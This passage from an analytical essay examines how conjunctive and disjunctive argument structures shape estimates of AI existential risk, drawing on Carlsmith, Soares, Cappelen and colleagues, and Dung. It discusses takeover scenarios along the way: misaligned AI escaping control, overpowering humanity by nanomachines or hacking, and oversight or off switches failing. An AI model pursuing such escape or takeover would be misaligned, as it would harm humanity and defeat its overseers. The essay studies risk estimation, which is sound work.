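Soares then gave an example of the kind of positive argument he thought Carlsmith should have considered. For humanity to reach 2070 alive, it would need all of the following:

- at least 20 years to prepare;
- a technical alignment problem that turns out to be fairly easy;
- a research culture that takes alignment seriously and is competent at it.

Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares made up the figures to show what such an argument feels like, and he says they are not his own estimates. They are easy to mistake for his because the resulting 77.5% chance of catastrophe is almost exactly what he got from Carlsmith's three premises.

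This list isn't a rewrite of Carlsmith's. If it were, every event that counted towards catastrophe on one would count against survival on the other, but the same event can count towards catastrophe on Carlsmith's and towards survival on Soares's. For example, if APS systems become feasible in 2045, that satisfies Carlsmith's first premise, which is a step towards catastrophe on his list. It also gives humanity more than 20 years to prepare from when the two men were writing, which is one of Soares's conditions for survival.

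The two alignment items are closer to being opposites, but not exact ones. Carlsmith compares how hard it is to build safe systems with how hard it is to build unsafe ones that people would want to deploy. His premise could be false even if alignment were hard, as long as unsafe systems looked too bad for anyone to want to deploy them. Carlsmith has no separate premise about research culture, and Soares has no item for what happens after a dangerous system escapes control. The outcomes also differ. If humanity were alive in 2070 but permanently under AI control, that would count as survival on Soares's wording and as catastrophe on Carlsmith's.

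Soares's fuller list, published in 2022 under the username So8res, has the same basic structure but splits the state of the world, the technical problem and the organisations into many smaller requirements. For example, some leading organisation must have enough time to align its system and use it to prevent others from destroying the world, researchers must spot every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and managers must be able to tell a real solution from a fake one.

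Soares calls this a toy model and admits that its requirements aren't all strict. A good enough technical solution might make up for weak international coordination or a badly run team, so some of the "and"s should be "or"s. He also grants that the items are correlated, mainly through humanity's general competence. The list assumes that people will face an alignment problem under time pressure, but they might avoid it if, say, fast and accurate emulations of human brains arrived before AGI. The probability of survival is at least the chance of avoiding the problem, however many requirements he adds to the list. He is pessimistic about those alternatives, though.

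A commenter called titotal objected that the post assumes, without stating it as a premise, that an early rogue AI would almost certainly defeat humanity. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, defended the near-certainty by arguing that human intelligence is far below what is possible. He cited AlphaGo Zero, which he said took about 72 hours of playing against itself to expose the weakness of 2,500 years of human thought about Go. He acknowledged that this does not prove human reasoning is equally weak in the sciences that depend on physical data, where the objection is strongest. Whether or not his reply succeeds, titotal was right that the post left out a premise, because a list of requirements for survival depends on a further claim about each item, that catastrophe follows if it is missing.

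Carlsmith made the same point about the shorter list. He found the example helpful, but replied that its result depends mainly on the probability that humanity needs all three conditions, and that this probability clearly shouldn't be 100%. People might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, for instance, and a research community that wasn't especially competent might still solve an easy version of the problem.

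He was also unsure what "the probability that you need all three" would mean, since it seems to be a probability about another probability. It is simpler to estimate the chance of survival when at least one condition is missing. The full calculation is:

P(survival) = P(all three) × P(survival | all three) + P(not all three) × P(survival | not all three)

Soares's multiplication gives the right answer if humanity always survives when all three conditions hold and never survives otherwise. If humanity would also survive in 30% of the futures where at least one condition fails, its total chance of survival rises from 22.5% to 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.3, or about 46%. If it would survive in 94% of those futures, the total would be about 95%, the same as Carlsmith's. Someone could therefore accept 50%, 75% and 60% for Soares's conditions and still agree with Carlsmith's original estimate, as long as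 they thought the conditions were mostly unnecessary.

The two lists can also be compatible if both give lower bounds on the risk. Carlsmith presents his 5% as a lower bound because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. If Soares's conditions are strictly necessary for survival, his illustrative figures give a lower bound of 77.5%. Both bounds hold if the true probability is at least 77.5%. The two conflict because Carlsmith also judges that his list captures most of the risk. Soares thought Carlsmith understood that 5% was a lower bound but was wrong to think it close to the true figure.

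### What it would take for both lists to be exact

Suppose one side claims that catastrophe occurs if and only if three events, C₁, C₂ and C₃, all occur, and the other claims that survival occurs if and only if three other events, S₁, S₂ and S₃, all occur. Every possible future ends in either catastrophe or survival, but not both, so if both claims are true, exactly one of the two lists must occur in full.

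Suppose all six events are independent and each has a probability of 50%, like six tosses of a fair coin. There are then 2⁶ = 64 equally likely futures.

| | All of S₁, S₂, S₃ occur | At least one of them fails |
|---|---|---|
| All of C₁, C₂, C₃ occur | 1 future | 7 futures |
| At least one of them fails | 7 futures | 49 futures |

Each chain has three events, which can turn out in eight ways, and seven of those leave the chain incomplete. Of the 64 combined futures, 7 × 7 = 49 complete neither chain and would be neither catastrophe nor survival, while one completes both chains and would be both. Only the other 14 make sense, so the two lists cannot both be exact.

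In this example, checking that the two probabilities add up to 100% would expose the problem, because each chain has a probability of 12.5% and the total is only 25%. But the probabilities can add up to 100% even when the problem remains. If each event had a probability of 79.4%, each chain would have a probability of 50% and the total would be 100%, yet both chains would be completed in a quarter of futures and neither in another quarter.

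Changing the probabilities can't fix this if the two chains are independent. If their probabilities are a and b, the probability that both are completed is a × b. This product must be zero for the lists to be exact, which means one chain must be impossible and the other certain. So when the outcome is uncertain, exact lists must depend on each other.

They must also depend on each other so strongly that any single failure on one list guarantees every event on the other. If C₁ fails, humanity survives, and that requires S₁, S₂ and S₃ all to occur. For Carlsmith's and Soares's lists, this would mean that weak incentives to build APS systems guaranteed at least 20 years of preparation, an easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. Likewise, an incompetent research culture would guarantee that APS systems became feasible by 2070. A common cause could make some of these events tend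 to occur together, but it would not produce guarantees like these, so at least one of the lists must be inexact.

Survival can still have an exact conjunctive form. In the four-event formula of Growiec and Prettner, both survival and catastrophe had one. But the parts of the conjunction for survival were "or" statements about the same four events that made up catastrophe. Two short lists of separate events, written by people with different worries, are unlikely to be related in this way.

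Most of the disagreement then concerns the 49 futures that complete neither chain. A sceptic who treats the catastrophe chain as exact counts all of them as survival and puts the probability of catastrophe at 8 out of 64, or 12.5%. A pessimist who treats the survival chain as exact counts all of them as catastrophe and puts it at 56 out of 64, or 87.5%. They agree on the probability of every event on both lists and that the events are independent, but their estimates differ by 75 percentage points because they make opposite assumptions about what happens when a chain is not completed.

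### Reconciling two conjunctive accounts

Soares proposed a test that makes these assumptions explicit. An estimator would list what catastrophe requires and, separately, what survival requires, assign probabilities to both lists, and then explain how both can be right. He argued that a conjunctive account of catastrophe is easy to reconcile with a disjunctive account of survival but hard to reconcile with a conjunctive one. Carlsmith found this framing helpful, though he thinks its value depends on how conjunctive a particular argument is.

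Suppose someone finds both Carlsmith's six probabilities and Soares's three illustrative ones reasonable. The two chains have probabilities of 5.1% and 22.5%, which add up to 27.6%. No matter how the events depend on one another, at least 72% of the probability belongs to futures that complete neither chain. To defend an overall risk estimate, that person has to say how those futures are likely to end.

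The philosopher Leonard Dung recommends a related comparison in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (2025). He observes that a list of ways AI could cause catastrophe may leave some out, so it gives a lower bound on the risk. A list of ways to survive may also leave some out, so it gives an upper bound. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, at least one of the estimates is wrong.

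To apply this to Soares's example, we have to assume that his three conditions are together sufficient for survival, as well as necessary. The probability of catastrophe then lies between 5.1% and 77.5%. These bounds don't conflict, but they are compatible with almost any view in the debate. Dung suggests narrowing the range by adding further, more concrete scenarios.

Soares's test also requires judging intermediate futures. Suppose APS systems arrive in 2035, alignment is hard and the research culture is careless. Misaligned systems do more than a trillion dollars of damage, and then governments shut them down. This future meets none of Soares's three conditions for survival, but Carlsmith's chain of events also stops before disempowerment. Once the damage has reached that scale, Carlsmith gives a 60% chance that it stops short of disempowering humanity, and Soares gives 5%.

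## Checking whether the list is complete

Carlsmith's and Soares's chains leave many futures undecided because neither list is complete. We can still learn something about the risk from an incomplete list, as long as we know whether the omissions make the estimate too high or too low.

The traveller completes the trip on 72 days out of 100, when the first train is on time and the connection runs. Suppose he oversleeps on 5 of those days. He still needs both trains, but they are no longer enough, so 72% overstates his chance. Suppose instead that he always wakes up on time, and a neighbour drives him on 5 of the other 28 days. The two trains are then enough, but he doesn't always need them, so 72% understates his chance. If he sometimes oversleeps and sometimes gets a lift, 72% could be too high or too low.

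The general rule is that if one event guarantees another, the second is at least as probable as the first. Applied to lists about AI, it gives these bounds:

| What the list contains | What to calculate | Bound on the probability of catastrophe | The same list after negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions that together guarantee catastrophe | Probability that all of them hold | Lower | Events of which at least one must occur for humanity to survive |
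| Conditions that are each necessary for catastrophe | Probability that all of them hold | Upper | Ways that are each sufficient for survival |
| Ways that are each sufficient for survival | Probability that all of them fail | Upper | Conditions that are each necessary for catastrophe |
| Conditions that are each necessary for survival | Probability that at least one fails | Lower | Failures that are each sufficient for catastrophe |

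The second and third rows are negations of each other. If catastrophe requires A, then "not A" is enough for survival. The first and fourth rows both give lower bounds, but they are not negations of each other. Negating the first gives a list like the "Doom Train", in which each claim may not be enough for survival on its own. Negating the fourth gives a list of failures that are each fatal, which is why Soares called catastrophe disjunctive.

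### Four survival stories

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, estimates the risk from a list of the kind in the third row. It starts from an argument with two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, one of the premises must have failed, and the article describes two ways each could fail.

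The article's time horizon is a few thousand years. Destruction of humanity here covers extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so severe that people can no longer make meaningful choices. It excludes futures where AI systems hold political power but leave people largely free in their personal lives. "Extremely powerful" systems are those capable of destroying humanity in this sense.

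Cappelen and colleagues raise difficulties for all four survival stories:

- **Technical plateau.** Scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful. The difficulty is that AI systems may help to improve AI, and that millions of merely human-level systems could be dangerous if they ran much of the economy and the weapons.
- **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans research that would make AI extremely powerful. The ban would have to hold everywhere, although each country and company would gain by carrying on. A serious accident might create the political will. Nuclear accidents did slow the building of reactors, but there is no precedent for a lesson of this kind shaping technology for a thousand years.
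- **Alignment.** Extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals prevent them from destroying humanity. They needn't be benevolent, since indifference would do. But they would still compete with people for resources and control, and companies would keep trying to replace indifferent systems with ones they could put to work.
- **Oversight.** People reliably detect and disable any system that aims to destroy humanity. Every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or an off switch, and small risks accumulate over thousands of years. Developers would also be tempted to trade some of their control for more power.

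The four stories work like layers of protection, and catastrophe occurs only if every layer fails. Cappelen and colleagues estimate its probability by multiplying the conditional probabilities of failure, as Bentham's Bulldog does with five stages. They compare this to tossing up to four biased coins. Heads on any toss saves humanity, and tails means tossing the next coin.

The article works through several sets of made-up figures. Each story's entry is the probability that the story succeeds if the stories to its left have failed.

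| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The article gives a range of roughly 24% to 81% for someone who puts each story between 5% and 25%, but the lower figure should be about 32%, since 0.75^4 is 0.316 (24% would be right for five stories). It also gives the strong optimist's chance of survival as 6,561 times the pessimist's, but that is the ratio between their chances of destruction. Their chances of survival, 99.99% and 34.4%, differ by less than a factor of three.

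Cappelen and colleagues reject the strong optimist's figures and conclude that the risk is significant, say at least 5%. Suppose there is an 80% chance that one of the plateaus saves humanity. To keep the total risk below 5%, the chance that alignment or oversight succeeds in the remaining futures must be above 75%. They see this as a strong commitment, but a 50% chance for alignment, and 50% for oversight if alignment fails, already gives 75%. Raising all four stories from 50% to 53% brings the total risk below 5%. The difficulties they raise are strong evidence against giving every story 90%, but it is much less clear that they rule out 53%.

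### Survival by a route nobody listed

The article briefly considers some stranger possible ways to survive. It treats intervention by God or aliens, and several misaligned AI systems holding one another in check, as special cases of oversight. It treats humans merging with their AI systems as a special case of alignment. It also mentions adding a category for other survival stories, but leaves that to the reader.

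Dung objects to how it handles the standoff between AI systems. In his example, many superhuman systems keep growing more powerful, so there is no plateau. Some or all of them have goals that conflict with human ones, so alignment has failed. Some are entirely beyond human control, so there is no oversight in the ordinary sense. Humanity survives because any system that tried to take over would face others of similar strength. Dung compares this to why no human has yet caused an existential catastrophe. No individual could do so, and large groups who might want to would struggle to coordinate. The arguments about fallible supervisors and off switches don't directly apply to this case.

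Anyone can make a list logically complete by adding "or any other way to survive", or by stretching the existing categories until they cover everything. Dung argues that this doesn't help. If an estimator puts oversight at 50% without ever thinking about a standoff, the 50% doesn't account for one, even if the definition of oversight covers it. The estimator also can't judge how probable "any other way" is without some idea of what it might contain. That last claim is a little too strong, since a long record of similar forecasts could show how often such lists miss something, although no such record exists for AI catastrophe.

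In their answer to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept standoffs as a fifth survival story and agree that in principle their method gives an upper bound on the risk. But their version is narrower than Dung's, whose example works even if every system is misaligned. They describe aligned AI systems restraining misaligned ones, and connect this to research on using weaker trusted systems to supervise stronger ones. They also point out that rival systems might fight instead of bargaining, and that a misaligned one might easily destroy humanity even with aligned ones around. So it is unclear how much the fifth story should lower the estimate.

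Cappelen and colleagues doubt that their method overestimates the risk by much. Suppose you estimate how likely a friend is to come to your party by listing the obvious reasons for staying away, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter. Your estimate is strictly an upper bound, because an unlisted reason might also keep your friend at home. But you understand quite well why people miss parties, so it would be odd if the reason turned out to be something else. They think their stories similarly capture most of the main ways humanity might plausibly survive.

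A list that covers most of the ways to survive can still greatly overstate the risk. Suppose the four stories account for 95% of the total probability of survival. The pessimist's stories give a 34.4% chance of survival, so the true chance is 34.4% divided by 0.95, or 36.2%, and the risk of catastrophe falls only from 65.6% to 63.8%. The moderate optimist's chance of survival rises from 93.75% to 98.7%, so the risk falls from 6.25% to 1.3%, which means the original estimate was almost five times too high.

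Cappelen and colleagues could fairly reply that this makes a large omission sound small. For the moderate optimist's risk to fall to 1.3%, unlisted routes would have to save humanity in 79% of the futures where all four stories fail. But the risk would fall below 5% if they did so in just over 20% of those futures. Anyone who claims the risk is at least 5% therefore has to show that unlisted rescues are unlikely once the listed ones have failed. An upper bound of 6.25% doesn't show this, because it is also compatible with a risk of 1%.

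Dung's remedy is to combine survival stories with arguments for catastrophe, and to check whether the lower bound on risk from the arguments exceeds the upper bound from the stories. Carlsmith's six premises give a lower bound of 5.1%, while the strong optimist's stories give an upper bound of 0.01%, so nobody can consistently accept both sets of figures for the same outcome. The different time frames make the conflict worse, since a catastrophe by 2070 is also a catastrophe within the next few thousand years. It might be smaller once definitions are taken into account, because some futures that Carlsmith would count as catastrophic disempowerment might leave people enough personal autonomy to count as survival in the other article. The moderate optimist's figures are consistent with Carlsmith's, and combining them would put the risk between 5.1% and 6.25%, although both sets could still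 be wrong.

### When a listed way to survive isn't enough

The survival stories give an upper bound only if each of them is sufficient for survival. Kate Vredenburgh of the London School of Economics doubts that a technical plateau is sufficient. She uses Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive risks, in which an abrupt event causes the catastrophe, and accumulative risks, in which many smaller changes gradually weaken society until some shock brings it down. Her example of an accumulative risk is a financial crisis. Banks can run down their reserves for years and still survive shocks by borrowing from each other, until reserves fall so low that one more shock spreads through the whole system. AI could likewise weaken political, economic and military institutions without becoming extremely powerful.

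Cappelen and colleagues reply that if relatively weak AI systems caused extinction over hundreds of years, this would not count as a technical plateau, because the systems would have been powerful enough to destroy humanity given time. This keeps the story sufficient for survival but makes it less likely, because AI progress must now stop before systems become capable of even slow destruction, not just before superintelligence. Anyone who estimated the story's probability with the weaker requirement in mind would need to lower their estimate.

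The same reply concedes that the article leaves out some failures. For example, the United States and China might fight a nuclear war because of their race to develop AI, even if neither ever builds a powerful system. If that counts as an AI catastrophe, a technical plateau doesn't guarantee survival, and the calculated risk may be too low. Unlisted survival routes may still make it too high. If both problems are present, the calculated risk is neither an upper nor a lower bound, like the 72% for a traveller who sometimes oversleeps and sometimes gets a lift.

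### Who bears the burden of proof

Cappelen and colleagues think their approach has the advantage of shifting the burden of proof. People tend to dismiss stories about AI destroying humanity as speculative. If they are asked instead how humanity will survive, they have to offer their own story, which may be just as speculative. Vredenburgh says that people debating AI risk usually start by assuming humanity will survive and look for ways it might not, whereas Cappelen and colleagues start by assuming powerful AI will destroy humanity and look for ways it could survive.

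Dung thinks the approach shows that both sides share the burden of proof. It is hard to argue convincingly either for a high probability of catastrophe or for survival, so neither side may treat its view as true just because no one has refuted it.

In a numerical estimate, the burden of proof determines which side is assigned the futures that nobody has described, like the 49 that completed neither chain in the coin-toss example. Assigning them all to one side isn't based on evidence about those futures, so Dung's position is better for estimating a probability. A burden of proof can make sense in policy, where a government might require a developer to show that a system is safe before releasing it. But such a rule settles what to do while the risk is uncertain and doesn't change the probability of catastrophe.

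### Catastrophes that bypass the chain

A chain of steps to catastrophe needs the same kind of correction as Soares's three conditions for survival. If R is the event that every step in the chain occurs, then

P(catastrophe) = P(R) × P(catastrophe | R) + P(not R) × P(catastrophe | not R).

The second product is the leak term, the probability of reaching catastrophe without completing the chain. If the steps together guarantee catastrophe, the first product equals P(R), and anyone who reports P(R) as the total risk assumes the leak is zero.

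*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, published in October 2026, makes this explicit. Its first term covers risk that runs through a civilisation-scale disaster. A second term covers futures where, without such a disaster, humanity goes extinct or permanently loses either the capacity for a viable civilisation or its influence over the future. For example, people could gradually hand over decisions to AI until they had no realistic way to take them back, without any single event that anyone would call a disaster.

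The paper gives no numbers, but a hypothetical example shows how much the second term could matter. If a disaster has a probability of 10% and leads to one of the three outcomes 20% of the time, that route contributes 2%. If 3% of the futures without a disaster end in gradual, permanent disempowerment, they add another 2.7%, which more than doubles the total.

A disaster can also happen without every step in the chain failing. The paper describes a sequence in which alignment, evaluation, containment, governance, intervention and recovery all fail. But a person who deliberately uses AI to cause a disaster doesn't need alignment to fail, because the system may be following its instructions. Multiplying the probabilities of all six failures would estimate the risk from one kind of accident and leave out misuse.

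Carlsmith thinks his leak is small, adding only a percentage point or two to his 5%. To see what the leak has to cover, we can ask which of his premises fails first. The table gives the probability that each of the first three premises is the first to fail, along with the kind of exception he mentions for it.

| First premise to fail | Probability | How a catastrophe could still happen |
|---|---|---|
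| APS systems are feasible | 35% | Systems that fall short of his definition seek power anyway |
| Strong incentives to build them | 13% | Someone builds them for another reason, such as scientific curiosity |
| Alignment much harder | 31.2% | Someone deploys a dangerous system unintentionally, though it doesn't look attractive to deploy |

These three rows cover 79% of all futures. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he suggests another exception, in which alignment is easy but people mishandle it anyway. This exception belongs in the third row. If just 5% of that row's futures ended in catastrophe, they would add 1.6 percentage points and use up most of his allowance.

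An allowance of one or two percentage points implies a 1% to 2% chance of catastrophe if at least one premise fails. Carlsmith defends this small figure by saying that the premises represent his main uncertainties fairly well. If he learned that one was false, he would be much less worried, at least about the next half-century. This is a judgement about his own reasoning, and someone with different worries could reasonably allow more. Soares expected unintended deployment to account for most of the leak, but also allowed for strange and surprising violations of Carlsmith's conditions. The leak can matter more when the chain is less probable, because more probability lies outside the chain.

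Carlsmith's extra point or two covers only catastrophes caused by AI systems seeking power, which is the outcome he chose to estimate. An estimate of all AI risk has to separately add futures where AI gives the wrong people too much power and futures where misaligned systems cause a catastrophe without seeking power.

### Evidence and detail mistaken for required events

A list can also include claims that the outcome doesn't require. Multiplying by the probability of such a claim makes the result too low, unless the claim is certain to be true.

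Engineers face this problem when they write an assurance argument, a structured case for trusting that a system is safe. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) treats several claims that must all hold differently from several pieces of evidence for a single claim. For a system to be safe, it may have to both work correctly and tolerate faults, so confidence that it is safe is lower than confidence in either claim. But two independent sets of tests may both support the claim that engineers have dealt with a particular hazard, in which case the second set raises confidence in that claim.

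Their standard formula shows how much the choice matters. With a neutral starting point, r favourable observations and s unfavourable ones give an expected probability of (r + 1) / (r + s + 2). Eight favourable observations and no unfavourable ones give 90%. If an independent source adds eight more for the same claim, the probability rises to 17/18, or 94%. If the second eight instead support a different claim, and both claims must be true, the probability of both is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

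Cappelen and colleagues raise four difficulties for alignment that are evidence in this sense: AI systems will tend to acquire goals that conflict with human ones, they will compete with people for resources and control, developers will replace indifferent systems, and existing alignment methods are weak. Alignment could fail even if three of the four were wrong, so a critic who gives each a 70% chance of being correct and multiplies to get 24% has not found the probability that alignment fails. In their answer to critics, Cappelen and colleagues explain that each difficulty is meant as a reason to lower the probability of alignment, not as proof. Refuting one should therefore raise that probability by an amount that depends on how much weight the argument carried.

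Several pieces of evidence can also be given too much weight when they share an assumption. The arguments about resources and about control both rely on the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, so a flaw in that idea would weaken both. Where sources overlap, Herd and colleagues average them instead of adding them up as if they were independent.

Vivid details cause similar trouble. In his comments on Carlsmith's draft, Soares describes an AI that spreads tiny machines into everyone's bloodstream and then kills all humans at once. Carlsmith replied that such stories are harder to tell without nanotechnology, biotechnology or almost unlimited hacking. Soares thought that hacking, biotechnology, direct manipulation of human minds and unknown physics could also work. For Soares, the tiny machines are one way for an AI to overpower humanity, and the item on the list is the broader claim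 that it can do so by some means. A critic who showed that such machines were impossible should lower the probability of that claim only to the extent that it depended on them.

The items on a list can be sorted by asking whether the outcome could still happen if each one were false. If it could not, the item is a required event and belongs in the chain. If the outcome could still happen but would be less likely, the item is evidence or one route among several, and it should affect the probability of whichever step it bears on. If the outcome would be just as likely, the item can be removed.

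You can't reliably tell how many events an argument requires from its length. Writers may add pages of explanation for newcomers without adding any conditions, or leave a crucial premise unstated when addressing colleagues. Carlsmith warns that compressing an argument into a few premises, or forecasting the conclusion directly, can hide how many things have to be true.

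## Choosing which events to count

Carlsmith warns that a short argument can hide how many things have to be true, which assumes that there is a definite number of them. Logic and probability don't determine that number, because anyone can write the same catastrophe, with the same probability, as one event or as a hundred. A count of steps therefore doesn't support any conclusion about the risk until someone gives a reason for dividing the catastrophe into those steps.

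### Splitting an event to order

Let E be catastrophe, and let A be any other event at all, such as a coin landing heads. Two identities then hold:

- E is the same event as "(E or A) and (E or not A)".
- E is the same event as "(E and A) or (E and not A)".

Let E be the AI outcome whose risk is being estimated, and let A be a coin landing heads. E is equivalent to "(E or A) and (E or not A)". If E occurs, both brackets hold. If E does not occur, they reduce to A and "not A", which can't both hold. E is also equivalent to "(E and A) or (E and not A)", because E must occur either with A or without it. So even though the coin has nothing to do with AI, we can use it to write E as two requirements or as two routes.

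Suppose catastrophe has a probability of 5% and we toss a fair coin. "Catastrophe or heads" then has a probability of 52.5%, and so does "catastrophe or tails". Both are true only if catastrophe occurs, so they depend heavily on each other. If the first is true, the second has a probability of only 5/52.5, or about 9.5%, and the chain rule gives back the original estimate, 0.525 × 0.095 ≈ 5%.

Requiring the events to be independent doesn't rule out such tricks. For example, if an event E has a probability of 25%, we can use a die to define two new events, A₁ and A₂. If E occurs, both occur. If E does not occur, a die roll decides which of them occur. On 1 or 2 only A₁ occurs, on 3 or 4 only A₂, and on 5 or 6 neither. Each of these three results has a probability of 25%, a third of the remaining 75%. The four combinations are therefore equally likely, as with two fair coins, so A₁ and A₂ are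 independent and each has a probability of 50%. They occur together exactly when E does.

The same construction works for any probability p and any number of events n, provided there is a rich enough source of randomness to draw on. Let r = p^(1/n), so that rⁿ = p. If E occurs, let all n events occur. If it does not, let a random device choose among the other patterns, giving a pattern in which k events occur and n − k fail the probability

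r^k (1 − r)^(n − k) / (1 − p).

These probabilities add up to 1, because the probability that at least one of n independent events of probability r fails to occur is 1 − rⁿ = 1 − p. Multiplying by the 1 − p chance that E fails gives r^k (1 − r)^(n − k), as independence requires. So E is the conjunction of n independent events with probability p^(1/n) each. If we apply the same construction to "not E" and negate the result, E becomes a disjunction of n independent events with probability 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n) each.

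For a 5% catastrophe, the figures are as follows.

| Number of independent events | Probability of each, if all are required | Probability of each, if any one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.4% | 2.53% |
| 3 | 36.8% | 1.70% |
| 6 | 60.7% | 0.85% |
| 20 | 86.1% | 0.26% |
| 100 | 97.0% | 0.05% |

Carlsmith's six probabilities multiply to about 5%, so their geometric mean is about 61%. The probabilities alone can't distinguish a list like his from one made with a random device. The difference is that people can investigate whether there will be strong incentives to build AI systems before they know whether the catastrophe will happen. Nobody could find out whether A₁ had occurred without first finding out whether the catastrophe had.

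### How vocabulary changes the count

Even if nobody would build a list with dice, relying on ordinary words to divide the world sensibly has its own difficulty. The philosopher David Miller found it while criticising attempts to measure how close a false theory comes to the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it with three words for the weather: hot, rainy and windy. It then defines two more words. Weather is "Minnesotan" if it is both hot and rainy or neither, and "Arizonan" if it is both hot and windy or neither. Anyone who knows whether it is hot, whether it is Minnesotan and whether it is Arizonan can work out whether it is rainy and whether it is windy, so the two vocabularies describe the same eight kinds of weather.

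Miller counted the errors in rival theories, but we can also use his example to count how many things have to change. Suppose today is hot, rainy and windy, which makes it hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan.

| Tomorrow's weather | Changes in ordinary words | Changes in Miller's words |
|---|---|---|
| Cold, rainy, windy | 1 (heat) | 3 (all) |
| Cold, dry, windy | 2 (heat, rain) | 2 (heat, Arizonan) |
| Cold, dry, still | 3 (all) | 1 (heat) |

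Suppose someone dreads a cold, dry, still day. In ordinary words, three things must go wrong for that day to occur, but in Miller's terms only one must. The probability of such a day is the same under both descriptions, so the example casts doubt on arguments from the number of steps, but not on the estimate itself.

The old words can be defined from the new ones just as the new ones were defined from the old: weather is rainy if it is both hot and Minnesotan or neither, and windy if it is both hot and Arizonan or neither. Logic therefore doesn't determine which words are basic, and independence doesn't always either. If heat, rain and wind are independent and each has a probability of 50%, then heat, Minnesotan and Arizonan are also independent, at 50% each. Independence does distinguish the two sets of words when the probabilities are uneven. If it rains on 20% of days, hot or cold, then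 20% of hot days and 80% of cold days are Minnesotan, so Miller's words describe dependent events. This is a weak reason to prefer the ordinary words, because the events in the die example were also independent, and no one would want to use them.

The encyclopedia describes two replies to Miller. One is that some words "carve reality at the joints" and others don't, and that developed science tells us which. Critics object that we would then need to know which words do this before we could judge anything. For example, learning that it is rainy favours a forecast of "cold, rainy, windy" over "cold, dry, windy" when we count errors in ordinary words, but it doesn't guarantee that advantage when we count them in Miller's. A defender can answer that evidence may also bear on which properties are genuine, for example by showing whether they enter into causal relations. The other reply is that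 the two vocabularies don't express the same possibilities, since days that are close together in one are far apart in the other. This removes the contradiction but has a serious drawback, because people who use different vocabularies could then no longer compare their theories.

For risk estimates, the first reply is more useful, because people who want to prevent a catastrophe need to know what could cause it.

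### Changing one event and leaving the rest alone

James Woodward's interventionist theory of causation offers a way to make this precise. Hoffmann-Kolss (2023) sets out its central test in *What Can Causal Powers Do for Interventionism?* A factor X is causally relevant to Y if some intervention on X changes Y, or the probabilities for Y, while everything not on the path between them stays fixed. The intervention must affect Y only through X. For example, giving someone a painkiller with a glass of water is a poor test of the painkiller, because the water may help a headache by itself.

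The test suggests that in a good list, each event can be changed without changing the others. Some of Carlsmith's premises do fairly well by this standard. For example, a government could make it less profitable to build AI systems that plan and act on their own, without necessarily changing how hard such systems are to align. The items made with a coin do badly. As long as there is no catastrophe, nobody can change one without changing the other, because turning the coin from heads to tails makes "catastrophe or heads" false and "catastrophe or tails" true.

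A clean intervention changes one property and leaves the others as they are, so which interventions count as clean depends on the vocabulary. A heater that warms the air without affecting the rain or wind changes one property in ordinary vocabulary but all three in Miller's. To change only the heat in Miller's vocabulary, an intervention would also have to change the rain and wind, so that the weather stayed Minnesotan and Arizonan.

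The same difficulty arises in causal modelling. Peter Spirtes showed that two different sets of variables can describe one causal system equally well. In *Green and grue causal variables*, Eberhardt (2016) extends this result to linear structural equation models, a large family in which each variable is a weighted sum of others plus some noise. ("Grue" is the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour word for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise.) He also asks how far interventions or a preference for simpler systems can help to choose between the descriptions. The indistinguishability turns out to be quite general, though Spirtes's example may look forced.

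In practice, people can choose between lists of events by looking at what they can act on directly. A heater changes the temperature, but no device acts directly on whether the weather is Minnesotan. For AI, people can use laws, budgets, training methods and off switches. What makes a list good therefore depends partly on what people can do, but the choice isn't arbitrary, because which tools exist and what they affect are matters of fact.

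An event can also be defined too broadly. Doctors once related heart disease to total cholesterol, which combines two kinds with opposite effects on the risk. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* explains that this makes total cholesterol unsuitable as a cause, because the effect of raising it depends on how someone does so. "AI development slows down" may have the same problem. If every company slows down, safety researchers gain time, but if only the most careful company does, a more reckless one may take the lead. An estimator who counts the slowdown as one event with one effect on survival implicitly averages over these cases.

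Hoffmann-Kolss argues that a property isn't disjunctive just because someone can write it with an "or". Eating an apple is the same as eating an apple with chocolate or eating an apple without it, but it is still a single, ordinary thing to do. Likewise, the second coin identity rewrites catastrophe as catastrophe with heads or catastrophe with tails, but this doesn't make catastrophe disjunctive.

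Her second point is that some disjunctions make it impossible to test for causes. Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether a woman's headaches cause her rash, so he gives her a painkiller and watches the rash. She is also allergic to apples, so he must not give her the painkiller with apple juice. Now suppose the model also includes an artificial factor, "she eats apples or takes no painkiller". If she has taken a painkiller and then eats an apple, this factor goes from false to true and the rash appears, so the factor counts as a cause of the rash by the interventionist test. But the painkiller is part of the factor's definition, so no one can give her the painkiller independently of it. A similar factor can be defined for any other treatment, so no experiment could ever count as a proper test of whether the headaches cause the rash.

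Ignoring correlations that come from definitions makes the problem worse. Before treatment, the woman has taken no painkiller, so the artificial factor is true. To keep it true after giving her the painkiller, the experimenter would have to feed her an apple. The rash would then appear as the headache went away, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that one affects the other.

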